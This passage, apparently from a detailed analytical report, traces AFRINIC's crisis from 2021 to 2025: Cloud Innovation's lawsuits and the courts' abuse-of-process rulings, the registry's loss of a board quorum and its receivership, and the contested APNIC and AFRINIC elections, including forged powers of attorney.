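| Attachment or seizure | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Civil claim or petition | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Appeal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Contempt of court | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 5 | 20 | 9 |

None of the 29 cases has ended in a final judgment for Cloud Innovation. But the company only needed to keep its membership during the dispute, and an interim order was enough for that. The injunction of 13 July 2021, for example, counts as set aside, but it ended because AFRINIC promised to do what the injunction required. The attachment of AFRINIC's accounts also eventually failed, but it stopped AFRINIC's payments for most of the summer.

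Among the other companies, Crystal Web brought five cases, LogicWeb and Larus Cloud Service four each, Africa on Cloud two, and Afri Holdings one, jointly with others. Three of these 16 cases produced injunctions. Nine have ended, none with a lasting win for the claimant, and AFRINIC lists the other seven as pending. Lu founded both Larus and Cloud Innovation, according to *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) by the Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies Internet policy. Companies he founded so account for 33 of the 53 entries.

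The rest are not all part of one campaign. LogicWeb and Afri Holdings were contesting AFRINIC's recovery of addresses after the earlier thefts. Africa on Cloud is closer to the main dispute because it announces some of Cloud Innovation's addresses. Africa on Cloud petitioned to have AFRINIC wound up in November 2021, more than three years before Cloud Innovation filed its own petition. The court set Africa on Cloud's petition aside in September 2023.

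These numbers are a rough measure of the burden. AFRINIC lists a request, a stay and an appeal separately, so one dispute can take up several entries. The list also seems to leave out an unfair-prejudice claim that Cloud Innovation filed in May 2021, and AFRINIC updates it unevenly, with one entry still listing a November 2022 hearing as upcoming. But AFRINIC had to instruct lawyers for nearly every entry, including those that the claimant withdrew within days.

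### Were the suits an abuse of process?

In November 2021 Cloud Innovation also went to court in Seychelles, its home country. In *Ex Parte Cloud Innovation Ltd* (2021), a judge of the Supreme Court of Seychelles heard only from the company and barred AFRINIC from ending the company's membership or refusing to renew it for 2022. The court voided the order in October 2022.

In Mauritius, AFRINIC withdrew its July undertaking on 25 November, arguing that Cloud Innovation had broken a promise to seek an early hearing of its appeal. Cloud Innovation asked twice for the withdrawal to be stopped and lost both times. On 1 December, AFRINIC wrote that its "temporary services" to the company might end at any time and would end by 31 December. Two days later another judge, again without hearing AFRINIC, barred it from ending Cloud Innovation's membership until the courts had settled the dispute.

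Meanwhile, Cloud Innovation's appeal against the judgment of 7 July 2021 went ahead. The Supreme Court of Mauritius heard it on 27 January 2022 (AFRINIC, 2022), and two judges dismissed it on 14 February in *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2022 SCJ 51). They counted eight applications for what was in effect the same remedy and remarked that Cloud Innovation seemed "bent on having multiple bites at the cherry". They regretted that its lawyers had not told them about the December injunction, which already gave Cloud Innovation what it was asking for, and held that pursuing the appeal would be an abuse of process. They added that, as far as they could tell, Cloud Innovation had not yet filed a main case, in which a court could decide the contract dispute. It filed an ordinary civil claim two months later.

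AFRINIC asked the judge handling the December injunction to dismiss that case as an abuse too. Its lawyers said this was Cloud Innovation's ninth application for interim relief, and argued that the company had exhausted its options in the court's commercial division and was trying other judges. Cloud Innovation's lawyers answered that no court had decided the real dispute, that their client wanted a trial, and that AFRINIC had twice refused to leave the company's membership alone until one could take place.

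On 19 July 2022, Judge Hamuth-Laulloo of the Supreme Court of Mauritius rejected AFRINIC's motion in *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2022 SCJ 253). The judge took the test from English cases, under which a party that repeats an application abuses the court's process unless circumstances have changed materially or it has learned something it could not reasonably have discovered before.

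The judge reviewed the earlier applications in order and found that a new event had prompted each request to protect the membership. The first followed AFRINIC's letter of 10 March, and the July applications followed the board's resolution of 8 July. The September applications followed a letter of 27 August, in which AFRINIC cited a witness's evidence that the company's addresses were being used for illegal practices, and that over two-thirds of 632 active sites involved illegal gambling, illegal film streaming or pornography. AFRINIC gave the company about two weeks to respond. The company asked a court to make AFRINIC identify the sites and did not reply to the letter. The last event was AFRINIC's letter of 1 December, in which it first set a date for ending its services.

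The judge also reasoned that Cloud Innovation was not relitigating the contract dispute, because its earlier applications had not led to any ruling on the contract. Both sides accepted that there was a serious matter to try, and striking out the case would have left it unresolved. The judge criticised AFRINIC too, saying it had "deliberately flouted" the order of 13 July 2021, although Cloud Innovation's contempt application on that point was still undecided.

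The ruling covers only one application, not Cloud Innovation's conduct in litigation generally. The judge declined to call the company vexatious "in respect of the application before me", and merely noted that it had filed several others in the commercial division for other reasons. Those included the attempt to seize AFRINIC's unused addresses. An $80 million defamation claim was also pending. The ruling does not contradict the appeal judges, who objected to the company appealing for relief it already had.

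Her reasoning about the membership is persuasive, since AFRINIC kept trying to end it and the company could hardly have done nothing. But under the test, a court considers separately whether there was a reason for each application and gives little weight to their combined burden on the defendant. A registry could therefore be worn down by lawsuits that each pass the test.

### What the 2026 measurements show

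With the contract claims still pending, much of the public evidence about how Cloud Innovation's customers use its addresses comes from outside the courts. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa*, a November 2026 article by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus, presents measurements that the data company IPinfo made on 24 October. IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses in use outside the region. Of these, 375,808 (81 per cent) belonged to blocks issued to Cloud Innovation.

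IPinfo locates an address by sending it test messages from more than 1,400 points around the world and timing the replies. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond came from at most 100 kilometres away. If a machine answers a test message from Frankfurt within three milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of Frankfurt and can't be in Africa. Slow replies are much less informative, because a message may have taken an indirect route. IPinfo also traces the messages' path through other networks.

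The Internet Governance Project estimates that AFRINIC has only ever held about 2 per cent of all IPv4 addresses, which would be around 86 million. Cloud Innovation holds about 7 per cent of that number but accounts for four-fifths of the addresses that IPinfo found abroad.

The 81 per cent, however, is a share only of the addresses detected outside Africa, and the 375,808 addresses make up only 6 per cent of Cloud Innovation's holding. The figure doesn't show whether or where the other 94 per cent are in use. It also describes October 2026, five years after AFRINIC tried to end the membership.

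A machine's location also can't settle whether the company broke its contract. CircleID's article compares the addresses to a ship registered in Mauritius that is given access to a shared resource to serve Senegal, then turns up in a Chinese port. The ship might be loading goods for Dakar, or it might have abandoned its stated purpose. Similarly, a server in Europe could be carrying traffic for African customers. Vitus concludes that AFRINIC has good grounds to ask for an explanation, but that the measurements don't prove a breach. To prove one, AFRINIC would need to compare the company's original applications with its customer contracts and show that the agreement forbids the difference.

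## AFRINIC loses its board and enters receivership, 2022 to early 2025

Only AFRINIC's board could end a membership, appoint a chief executive or call the meeting at which members elect a new board. By July 2022, while the contract claims awaited trial, the board had too few directors to do any of this, partly because of court orders that three companies had obtained against the registry.

### Two quorums

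AFRINIC's bylaws set separate quorums for the annual members' meeting and the nine-seat board. The members' meeting needs ten people: four regional directors, one of the two non-regional directors and five resource members. The chief executive doesn't count toward this quorum, so five of the eight elected directors must attend. A board meeting needs a majority of the directors and at least five, counting the chief executive.

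These quorum rules protect members by preventing two or three directors from meeting with a few friendly members and choosing their own successors. The regional requirement also makes it harder for one part of Africa to decide for the rest. But the drafters seem to have worried about absent directors and not about vacant seats. If a members' meeting lacks a quorum, it adjourns for a week and proxies then count, but the quorum of ten must still include five elected directors. Under a definition that members amended in 2020, the directors are a "Board" only when there are enough of them for a quorum.

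The bylaws and Mauritian company law offered several ways to fill a seat, and each had an obstacle.

| Way to fill a seat | What it required | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Election at the annual meeting | A board to call it and five elected directors present | An injunction in 2022, then too few elected directors |
| Appointment by the board | A board of at least five | Excludes seats left empty by an expired term |
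| Special members' meeting | A request to the board from 5 per cent of members | No board to call the meeting |
| Written resolution | Approval by 75 per cent of members entitled to vote | About 1,800 organisations would have to sign |
| Appointment by a court | An application from a shareholder or creditor | Judges set aside three of four applications |

Without a board or a judge, members could have acted only by written resolution. But they cast just 177 votes in the disputed 2018 election, according to MyBroadband's *Rescue mission for Africa's Internet registry* (2025). It is also doubtful whether a written resolution could elect directors, because the bylaws tie elections to the day of the annual meeting.

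### The election of June 2022

AFRINIC held its annual meeting in June 2022, but an injunction prevented the election of directors. The NRO attributed it to Cloud Innovation and complained that the judge had granted it *ex parte*, after hearing only the applicant. AFRINIC's case list suggests that the applicant was Larus Cloud Service, Lu's other company. Larus applied on 16 May and obtained the only injunction the list records as granted that spring.

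Some directors' terms then ended with nobody to replace them. In *Fwd*, a message to AFRINIC's policy mailing list, Noah (2022) counted five directors still in office that July. The five probably included the chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, since four remained after he left. If so, AFRINIC had just enough directors for a board meeting but was already one short of the five elected directors it needed for a members' meeting.

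Africa on Cloud, the South African company that announces some of Cloud Innovation's addresses, then challenged one of the five directors, Abdalla Omari, who held the seat for Eastern Africa. Members had elected him in September 2020 for two years, and the board had just made him vice-chair, according to Sookun (2022), in *AFRINIC to not include Dr. A. Omari*. An interim order of 14 June barred AFRINIC from holding any board meeting with Omari present as a director, which left four directors who could meet. The order also barred the board from extending any elected director's term, which would have been the obvious stopgap while AFRINIC couldn't hold an election.

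### The order of 30 June 2022

Crystal Web, a defunct South African Internet provider, obtained the next court order. According to a MyBroadband report quoted in Slashdot's *Africa's Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership*, the company's case finally left AFRINIC's board without a quorum.

Kayihura summarised the order in an email to members, which Sookun reported in *Supreme Court of Mauritius prohibits AFRINIC CEO...*. The order prohibited AFRINIC from acting on a board resolution of October 2021, on the ground that the company did not have a board "in existence as per the law". It also prohibited Kayihura from acting as a director by virtue of his job as CEO until an election reconstituted the board.

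The judge made this interim order after hearing only Crystal Web, and AFRINIC had until 14 July to respond. The statement about the board was the judge's reason for a temporary prohibition. The order removed no director, and Kayihura kept his job until November. BTW Media's *AFRINIC Official Receiver reinstated, elections to go ahead by end of year* later described the board and chief executive as "disbanded", which overstates what the order did. AFRINIC's list still shows the case as unresolved.

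A later appeal supports this narrower reading. In *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), the Supreme Court of Mauritius recorded as undisputed that AFRINIC had four directors in September 2023, too few for a quorum. If the court had dissolved the board in 2022, there would have been no directors left.

At the time, the two sides argued on AFRINIC's mailing lists about whether it still had a board. Paul Hjul, who had given sworn evidence for Crystal Web, wrote that AFRINIC had no board as a matter of law and warned that anyone who ignored the order risked contempt of court. Noah replied that no director had resigned or been lawfully removed. Each was partly right, since AFRINIC had directors but could not assemble a board. Sookun thought Kayihura could still run the registry from day to day but could not represent the board in lawsuits, and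 he invited lawyers to correct him. Crystal Web began contempt proceedings against Kayihura that October and withdrew them two years later.

AFRINIC's critics held it responsible for much of this. Hjul blamed the board's "wrongful conduct" before the annual meeting. MyBroadband reported that AFRINIC had repeatedly ignored members' warnings about breaches of company law and had sometimes disregarded judgments. Since board terms end on a known schedule, an earlier board could have reduced the danger by proposing a bylaw that let the remaining directors call an election, however few were left.

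### The registries write to Mauritius

On 12 July 2022 the heads of the other four registries wrote to the Mauritian foreign minister and attorney general on behalf of the NRO. They said that Cloud Innovation had filed more than 25 lawsuits and abused the legal process. They objected mainly to *ex parte* orders, such as the 2021 freeze on AFRINIC's accounts. They urged the government to consider AFRINIC's repeated requests for recognition as an international organisation, which "might lead to more appropriate outcomes". They added that it would be very unfortunate if Mauritius proved to be the wrong place for the registry.

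The letter angered some members of RIPE NCC, whose managing director had signed it. Steffann (2022), in *NRO letter to Mauritian Government*, objected that the registries were asking a government to interfere with its courts. He disliked Lu's way of doing business but thought some of the lawsuits had merit and that the judges should decide them. He also objected to organisations from outside Africa lecturing Mauritius about its legal system. He later apologised for his angry wording but not for the criticism, and said he had found no sign in AFRINIC's minutes that it had ever sought the status.

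Other members attacked the legal idea. Franco Tauceri wrote that an international organisation needs a treaty between states, and that AFRINIC had none. Alex de Joode pointed out that the other registries had no such status either. Hank Nussbacher defended the letter, saying the NRO existed to do this sort of thing. RIPE NCC's managing director and chairman replied that AFRINIC had asked for help, that the legal teams of all five registries had worked on the text, and that registries regularly deal with governments, for example over sanctions. The Number Resource Society (NRS), Lu's lobbying group, sent its own open letter to the registries' communities.

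Neither side resolved a problem with the NRO's proposal. In the letter, the NRO promised that AFRINIC would remain subject to Mauritian law and that the courts would still provide a reasonable check. But a judge could still have frozen AFRINIC's accounts unless recognition came with immunity from suit. If that immunity were full, a member that AFRINIC had treated unfairly would have had nowhere to sue, unless the registry offered binding arbitration or some other tribunal. According to Steffann, the head of one registry told him privately that they only wanted to rule out *ex parte* orders, a much smaller request that a legislature could grant without making AFRINIC an international organisation.

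### Nobody to run the company or instruct its lawyers

Section 136 of the Mauritian Companies Act lets a court appoint directors when a company has too few for a quorum and cannot practicably appoint more under its own rules. This seems to fit AFRINIC's situation. Crystal Web applied under the section on 5 July 2022, Kayihura on 18 July, and Silvio Almada and Benjamin Eshun that November.

Eshun, one of the remaining directors, asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to choose three directors from five people whom AFRINIC's nomination committee had already approved (*Benjamin Adzenyamebeye Eshun v African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd*, 2023). The three would have served until the 2023 annual meeting and, with the four directors in office, would have given AFRINIC a board of seven, enough to call an election. The court set aside his application, as it did Kayihura's and Almada's.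 AFRINIC lists Crystal Web's application as still open.

Kayihura's contract ended on 4 November 2022, and there was no board to renew it. AFRINIC thereby lost the person who appointed the staff committee that runs elections. It also lost the person authorised to instruct its lawyers in all its cases against Cloud Innovation. The board had given Kayihura that authority by name in August 2021, in the same resolution that retained the lawyers, and had named no successor or deputy.

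### Cloud Innovation asks for a receiver

On 7 March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the bankruptcy division of the Supreme Court to put AFRINIC into receivership until Cloud Innovation's main claim was decided. Wilberforce Chambers, a set of barristers whose account takes Cloud Innovation's side, calls that claim one of shareholder oppression, meaning that those who control a company have treated a shareholder unfairly. Cloud Innovation also asked the court to stop AFRINIC from moving abroad, merging or submitting to a takeover.

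AFRINIC raised three objections. It argued that Cloud Innovation should first put up $100,000 as security for costs, because it was a foreign company with no land or buildings in Mauritius. It also argued that Cloud Innovation had no right to bring the case, because it was not a member or shareholder under the Companies Act. (AFRINIC's bylaws give that status only to directors.) Finally, it argued that Cloud Innovation was abusing the court's process by seeking a remedy for a situation the company had itself caused.

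The last objection was potentially the strongest, but AFRINIC never got to argue it fully. Its lawyers had filed no sworn evidence, to avoid a dispute over who could give it for a company without a board. They spent much of 7 September cross-examining Cloud Innovation's attorney. When the hearing resumed on 11 September, Cloud Innovation's barrister, K. Singla, challenged the AFRINIC lawyers' right to appear, and they produced the resolution of August 2021 in response. The judge held that AFRINIC had neither a quorate board nor a chief executive and could not rely on a two-year-old resolution, so she excluded its lawyers from the case.

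The judge continued the hearing the next day because the directors' terms were due to expire on 18 September. AFRINIC's head of stakeholder development asked to speak for the staff, but she refused because no board had authorised him. AFRINIC's head of finance and its internal legal adviser were also in court, but nobody asked for their views. After hearing Singla, the judge ruled that Cloud Innovation had the right to apply and granted the receivership.

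The order of 12 September 2023 gave the receiver a narrow job. He was Vasoodayven Virasami, the Official Receiver of the Mauritian Insolvency Service, according to Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023). He had six months to preserve AFRINIC's assets and the value of its business, hold a board election under its constitution and see to the appointment of a chief executive, and he could ask the court for more time. The judge gave him no say in whether Cloud Innovation could keep its addresses. AFRINIC could not relocate, merge or restructure.

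### Support from both sides

The NRO (2023) welcomed the receiver, though a year earlier it had accused the company that requested him of abusing the courts. It expected him to keep services running for members, and it saw the election timetable as a way for AFRINIC to regain a working board and participate fully in the NRO again. BTW Media reported the judgment as a win for Cloud Innovation, which had argued that AFRINIC was not properly constituted.

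Some Africans in ICANN's community had proposed something similar at a meeting in Accra that July, according to *AFRINIC is not undergoing liquidation*, a message sent to an ICANN mailing list. They wanted AFRINIC itself to ask for an election under court supervision. The Internet Governance Project's *AFRINIC Receivership* (2023) called the order "a structured remediation" and took it as evidence that private governance by contract can correct itself, with courts as a check.

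That judgment was premature, because the remedy had not yet produced a board. The agreement was also limited. AFRINIC's supporters and opponents both needed an election and could both hope to win it, so supporting a receiver did not commit either side to accepting the result. In July 2025 the prime minister of Mauritius, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, said he had been advised that the process leading to receivership was "legally questionable", according to MyBroadband.

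### An appeal suspends the receivership

Virasami had been in charge for sixteen days when an attorney lodged an appeal in AFRINIC's name on 28 September 2023, with Eshun as the company's representative. According to BTW Media, Eshun claimed that the Official Receiver was unsuitable because of an association with Cloud Innovation. The appeal judges did not rule on this allegation. Under Mauritian law the appeal automatically suspended the order, and the suspension lasted more than a year. The only security the court required was 25,000 rupees, a little over $500.

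Cloud Innovation tried to get around it. On 4 October it obtained an interim order against Eshun and Viv Padayatchy, a former chair of AFRINIC, but Eshun had the order discharged. AFRINIC now had no receiver in charge, no chief executive and no board with a quorum.

The staff kept the register running, for which the NRO thanked them, so organisations that already held addresses kept their most important service. But AFRINIC had been unable to allocate addresses to its members, according to a news report reposted in Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*. A network that couldn't get a block of 1,024 addresses from the registry had to buy or lease one. At the mean price of August 2026, such a block costs about $20,800, while AFRINIC's annual fee for it is $1,400.

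Without annual meetings, members also could not elect directors, vote on the accounts or appoint an auditor. Anyone could still propose a change to address policy, but only a board with a quorum could ratify it. Above all, AFRINIC still faced dozens of court cases and could not reliably defend itself.

### The ruling of 15 October 2024

Two appeal judges considered who could act for AFRINIC. Under the bylaws, a director's three-year term expires on the date of the annual meeting held around the third anniversary of the appointment. Members had elected Eshun on 18 September 2020. AFRINIC's barrister, A. Moollan, argued that Eshun was still a director because no such annual meeting had taken place.

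The judges disagreed. The law required AFRINIC to hold its next annual meeting within fifteen months of the last one, which meant by September 2023. The judges followed an English case about a Sherlock Holmes society, in which the court treated a director as having left office on the last day the meeting could lawfully have been held. They reasoned that otherwise directors could stay in office indefinitely as long as nobody held a meeting.

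This rule is a sensible safeguard against directors trying to stay in office, but it also applies when someone else has blocked the election. An opponent who delays elections long enough can therefore empty the board without anyone voting against the directors.

Moollan also relied on cases in which directors kept a residual power to challenge a receiver's appointment. The Supreme Court of Mauritius accepted the principle but held that at AFRINIC only a board with a quorum had this power, so Eshun could not have used it alone even if he had still been a director. The judges also found that the lawyers lacked authority, because the two parts of the 2021 resolution, read together, required them to have instructions from Kayihura for new cases, and Kayihura had left.

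There was therefore no valid appeal, and the judges never considered whether the receivership was justified. On their reasoning, it seems that only the receiver could have appealed in AFRINIC's name. The lack of a board was the main reason for the receivership and also prevented the company from contesting it.

The judges restored the September 2023 order, called the election of a board "a matter of utmost urgency" and gave Virasami two months to complete it. The NRO (2024) welcomed this ruling as well and urged members to take part in the election.

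The 15 December deadline passed without an election. On 10 February 2025 Cloud Innovation applied for a different receiver, and the court replaced Virasami with Gowtamsingh Dabee. The company publicly supported Dabee as he prepared an election for June, according to BTW Media, but AFRINIC's list shows that by September Cloud Innovation was asking the court to replace him too.

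## Contested elections at APNIC and AFRINIC, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, while AFRINIC had no means of holding an election, people connected with Lu Heng stood for the Executive Council, the board of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry. The council consists of seven elected members and the director general. Four of the elected seats were open, so a group that won all four would have gained a majority of the elected members in a single vote.

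### The 2023 election at APNIC

Thirteen candidates stood, including Lu and five others whom the NRS endorsed. In his candidate statement (APNIC, *Lu Heng*, 2023), Lu pledged to cut membership fees by at least 30 per cent, restructure the registry, re-incorporate it in Singapore and ensure a free market "where businesses are free to run unhindered". Seven organisations, including Huawei International, nominated him. APNIC checked his eligibility and found no reason he could not serve.

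The move to Singapore would have put APNIC, an Australian company, under different courts and company law. Information Age's *Reports of threats over IP address control* quotes Lu calling the registries "obsolete" because blockchain and other technologies could now keep addresses unique. A rival candidate, Rob Thomas, told the same publication that a "misguided group" wanted to remove all controls on allocation so that the last addresses would run out and prices would rise. This seems a weak motive, since APNIC was already handing out only 512 addresses at a time. A company that leases addresses probably had more to gain from influencing the rules for blocks that members already held.

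APNIC's *EC election voting procedures* base a member's number of votes on its address holdings. A member without addresses has one vote, and a member with up to 1,024 IPv4 addresses has two. The number then doubles with each eightfold increase in the holding, up to 64 votes for members with more than about 4.2 million addresses. A large IPv6 holding can also raise the number. Members may give their full number of votes to each candidate they choose, up to the number of seats.

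Large members therefore have more votes, but not nearly in proportion to their addresses. Thirty-two members with 1,024 addresses each can together match the votes of one member that holds over 128 times their combined total. Splitting addresses among more members also increases the total number of votes. One member with 8,192 addresses has four votes, while eight members with 1,024 each have sixteen in total.

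National Internet registries, which distribute addresses within one country or territory, are members of APNIC and among its most influential voters. Kansal (2022) complained on a mailing list that the companies these registries serve have no vote at APNIC, whereas their counterparts at LACNIC do. Karl Kloppenborg, an Australian computer scientist who campaigned against the NRS's candidates, circulated a list of six alternatives. Two were Australians, and the other four had ties to the national registries of Taiwan, India, Japan and China. One of his supporters recommended those four in particular because the national registries already controlled many votes.

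Those four (Kenny Huang, Roopinder Singh Perhar, Yoshinobu Matsuzaki and Anlei Hu) won, and none of the NRS's candidates did. BTW Media's *What's wrong with APNIC EC Election 2024* (2024) gives totals of 33,247 votes for 2023 and 9,604 for 2024, when members filled three seats. These are probably weighted votes summed across all candidates, so they don't show how many of APNIC's roughly 9,700 members took part. Per seat, the 2023 total is about two and a half times the 2024 total. Either many members who usually don't vote did so in 2023, or a smaller number of large ones did.

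### Complaints that voters did not hear about

APNIC adopted a code of conduct for candidates in December 2022. APNIC (2022) explained that members had reported offers of money or gifts for votes in earlier elections, and unsolicited emails to contacts taken from WHOIS. APNIC thought these practices were not widespread and had not changed any result.

APNIC found the first breach on 7 February 2023. Its *EC Election Nominee Code of Conduct* (2023) records the finding that Larissa Santos, one of the candidates from Lu's company Larus, had emailed a member using contact details that were "highly unlikely" to come from anywhere but the member list or WHOIS. Members then reported calls from people who impersonated APNIC's staff and urged them to vote for certain candidates. Others received anonymous threats. According to Information Age, one member told APNIC that a caller had said "keep your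 mouth closed about APNIC. You will lose". APNIC reported the threats to law enforcement, but anonymous calls are poor evidence against any particular candidate.

On 21 February APNIC brought in Maddocks, an Australian law firm, to judge the complaints. Maddocks' *APNIC Code of Conduct for EC Nominees Chair's Statement* (2023) covers 32 complaints, 31 of which the firm finished investigating. For each, the firm asked whether a breach was more likely than not. It found grounds to conclude that candidates had misused WHOIS, member data or mailing lists in nine cases, and that they had also failed to promote the integrity of the election in seven of those nine. It found no basis for eight complaints and had too little information to assess the other 14.

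APNIC published only one of the nine breaches before the vote. In the other eight cases, candidates threatened to seek injunctions against publication, and APNIC decided not to risk delaying the election (APNIC, 2023). Under the code, members were supposed to learn about breaches before the result, but the threats prevented this without a court hearing. Maddocks named nobody in its statement, so the eight unpublished findings can't be attributed to any one slate.

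The day after the result, JPNIC, Japan's national registry, wrote to the Executive Council. JPNIC's *An Appeal for Reinforcement of the Governing Mechanism of APNIC* (2023) pointed out that the bylaws specified no action against the misconduct beyond warning people about it. Members tightened the rules on candidates later that year. The arguments were about how candidates had campaigned, and the election chair had received no complaints about the voting itself. Members voted through their APNIC accounts, using two-factor authentication.

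### Nominations and court challenges at AFRINIC

At AFRINIC two years later, the ballots themselves came into question. In April 2025, the receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, announced that members would elect a board in June, first online and then in person on 23 June. AFRINIC had no board to appoint a nomination committee, so Dabee chose the committee's leaders. He picked barristers from the United Kingdom because he was worried about interference. Simon Davenport KC chaired the committee, according to BTW Media's *Should AFRINIC elections be managed by an external body* (2025).

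The NRS endorsed one candidate for each of the eight seats. In an email to members, quoted in BTW Media's *8 men hoping to lead AFRINIC into the future*, it promised title deeds to addresses, no membership fees and a self-sustaining registry free of corruption. Title deeds would have affected the central issue in the dispute with Cloud Innovation, because an owner does not have to show a continuing need for its property. The promise to abolish fees is hard to reconcile with financial stability, since most of AFRINIC's income comes from fees.

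The NRS's candidate for Southern Africa was Paul Wollner, chief executive of Africa on Cloud, one of the companies that had sued AFRINIC. On the other side, Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, backed much the same candidates as two South African industry groups, the Internet Service Providers' Association (ISPA) and the South African Network Operators Group.

Before the vote, Cloud Innovation appeared in Mauritius's company records as a registered member of AFRINIC, a class of membership that the bylaws reserve for directors. Lu called this a legal technicality. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics also objected that two people on the nomination committee had earlier given an opinion in favour of the company's registration. On 6 June, ICANN published its concerns about the election.

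The Tanzanian Internet Service Providers Association (TISPA) obtained an interim order on 13 June that delayed the election, because it was concerned about the voting rights of members who had joined after September 2023. On 18 June ICANN applied under Mauritius's Insolvency Act to have the nomination committee replaced immediately. Judge Mary Jane Lau Yuk Poon of the Supreme Court of Mauritius dismissed both challenges the next day.

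The judge held that ICANN lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal interest to bring the application. She also thought the remedy would do harm, because AFRINIC had been "operating in a vacuum without a board", according to the court minutes quoted by BTW Media (2025), and a new committee would delay the election again. In her view, ICANN would not be "acting reasonably and responsibly" if it insisted. She blamed the Registrar of Companies, not AFRINIC or its receiver, for entering Cloud Innovation in the company records without waiting for the legal formalities.

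Both sides described the outcome as a success. Dabee told members that Cloud Innovation had been listed in error and was only a resource member. ICANN's general counsel said ICANN had obtained a ruling requiring this announcement, but AFRINIC denied this. The Internet Governance Project called ICANN's intervention "a lamentable over-reach" and expected a free and fair vote.

AFRINIC had gone nearly three years without a working board, so the judge had good reason to worry about delay. But the ruling also meant that ICANN, which recognises the registries, could not challenge how one of them ran its election, at least by this route. ICANN's application concerned who sat on the nomination committee, but the trouble four days later came from the rules on who could vote on a member's behalf, and the same committee stopped the voting.

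### Votes by power of attorney

AFRINIC's bylaws allow one member to hold proxies for up to five others at an in-person vote. The June rules also allowed anyone who presented a member's power of attorney, a document authorising them to act for that member, to cast its vote. The rules set no limit on how many members one person could represent this way. ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Lindqvist (2025), complained to Dabee about this in *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election*.

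ISPA (2025) reported that people arrived on 23 June with more than 800 purported powers of attorney. AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members at the time. Under the limit on proxies, at least 160 people would have been needed to cast that many votes. Members cast only 177 votes in the disputed 2018 election, so a few people holding 800 could easily have decided every seat.

Some members discovered the problem when they tried to vote. According to ISPA, staff told one member's authorised representative that somebody else had already voted for the organisation, using a power of attorney it had never given. Another member's representative learned that AFRINIC's staff had recorded a power of attorney for the organisation, but it had disappeared from the record when the representative asked for a copy. Lindqvist reported that other members found out only after voting had stopped.

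BTW Media's *What AFRINIC's legal battle means for African internet users* (2025) gives a different account of the trigger, in which AFRINIC's staff telephoned an address holder named in one of the documents, who denied signing it. Both accounts could be true, since staff might well have called a member after somebody complained. At 17:32, shortly before the polls were due to close, the nomination committee announced that it had frozen the vote to make enquiries.

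It is less clear who was behind the disputed documents. BTW Media's *AFRINIC election crisis triggered by one proxy* (2025) says the most prominent collector of voting rights was a firm called Number Resource Limited, which represented dozens of small address holders. Lindqvist made no findings, but he asked Dabee whether the NRS or any other third party had obtained powers of attorney by fraud. He also passed on reports that the NRS had contacted members in a way that suggested it had the list of authorised voters, and said ICANN had seen an NRS endorsement message with AFRINIC's logo.

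ISPA's lawyer opened a criminal case with the Mauritian police that evening. Emtel, a Mauritian telecommunications company, and the Mauritius Digital Promotion Agency also complained to the police. In August 2026, the police were still investigating two alleged forgeries.

Dabee at first seemed ready to continue with the election. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) reports that on 25 June he announced that counting had continued, but that evening he gave in to objections from ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government and annulled the election. Other accounts date the annulment to 26 June, the deadline Lindqvist had set for answers about the election.

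Annulment was probably the safer choice, though AFRINIC could perhaps have called all 800 or so members and thrown out only the false documents. BTW Media presented the annulment as an overreaction that cancelled hundreds of valid votes because of one "phantom" vote. But ISPA reported several cases from around Africa, and another article by BTW Media (2025) acknowledged that some of the documents appeared forged. If a document had really vanished from the record, staff could not be sure they still had a complete set to check. Members who had registered with notarised proof of authority did lose their votes through no fault of their own, and Dabee could have avoided the annulment by applying the limit of five to powers of attorney from the start.

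### The September election

The court gave Dabee until 30 September to hold another election. In his *Notice to AFRINIC members and the internet community* (2025), he ruled out both proxies and powers of attorney. ISPA's update describes the other changes, which AFRINIC presented to members at a webinar in July.

| Part of the election | June 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Online and in person | Online only |
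| Voting for another member | Up to five proxies per person, unlimited powers of attorney | Not allowed |
| Naming a member's voter | Notarised statement for online voting | One form, with notice to all the member's contacts |
| Check on the voter | None on powers of attorney, according to ISPA | Contacts may object, and AFRINIC tries to confirm the voter's authority |
| Nomination committee | Led by British barristers | One representative from each region |

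AFRINIC also planned to publish the full list of voters in advance. A forger who in June needed only a convincing document would in September have had to get past the member's other contacts, AFRINIC's own check and anyone who read the list. A public list also shows campaigners whom to lobby, but it helps all of them equally. Lindqvist had complained in June that one group seemed to have a list the others lacked.

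The September election filled all eight elected seats, and AFRINIC had a working board for the first time since 2022. Smart Africa had endorsed seven of the eight winners.

That could indicate wide support. In June, network operators and service providers in South Africa had chosen candidates similar to those chosen by an alliance of governments, although the two groups' interests often differ. Under the new rules, no one person could deliver hundreds of votes. Members who wanted AFRINIC to keep checking how holders used its addresses also had a reason to reject the NRS's programme.

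Seven wins out of eight are weak evidence of wide support, because a group with a slim majority can win every seat when the same members fill all eight at once. A board elected normally, a few seats at a time, would be harder to sweep. Smart Africa's role also matters because ICP-2 requires a registry to be independent. AFRINIC's members include governments and public institutions, some of which might follow the lead of an alliance of their own governments.

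An endorsement doesn't prove control, however. In 2025 the NRS endorsed the same four people who had defeated its candidates at APNIC in 2023, according to BTW Media's *NRS endorses 4 candidates for APNIC Executive Council Election 2025* (2025), but nobody would conclude from this that it controlled them. The September result looks more like a broad coalition against the NRS than a takeover by Smart Africa. The board's conduct would be better evidence, especially any decision about addresses in which a government-owned operator and a private one had opposing interests.

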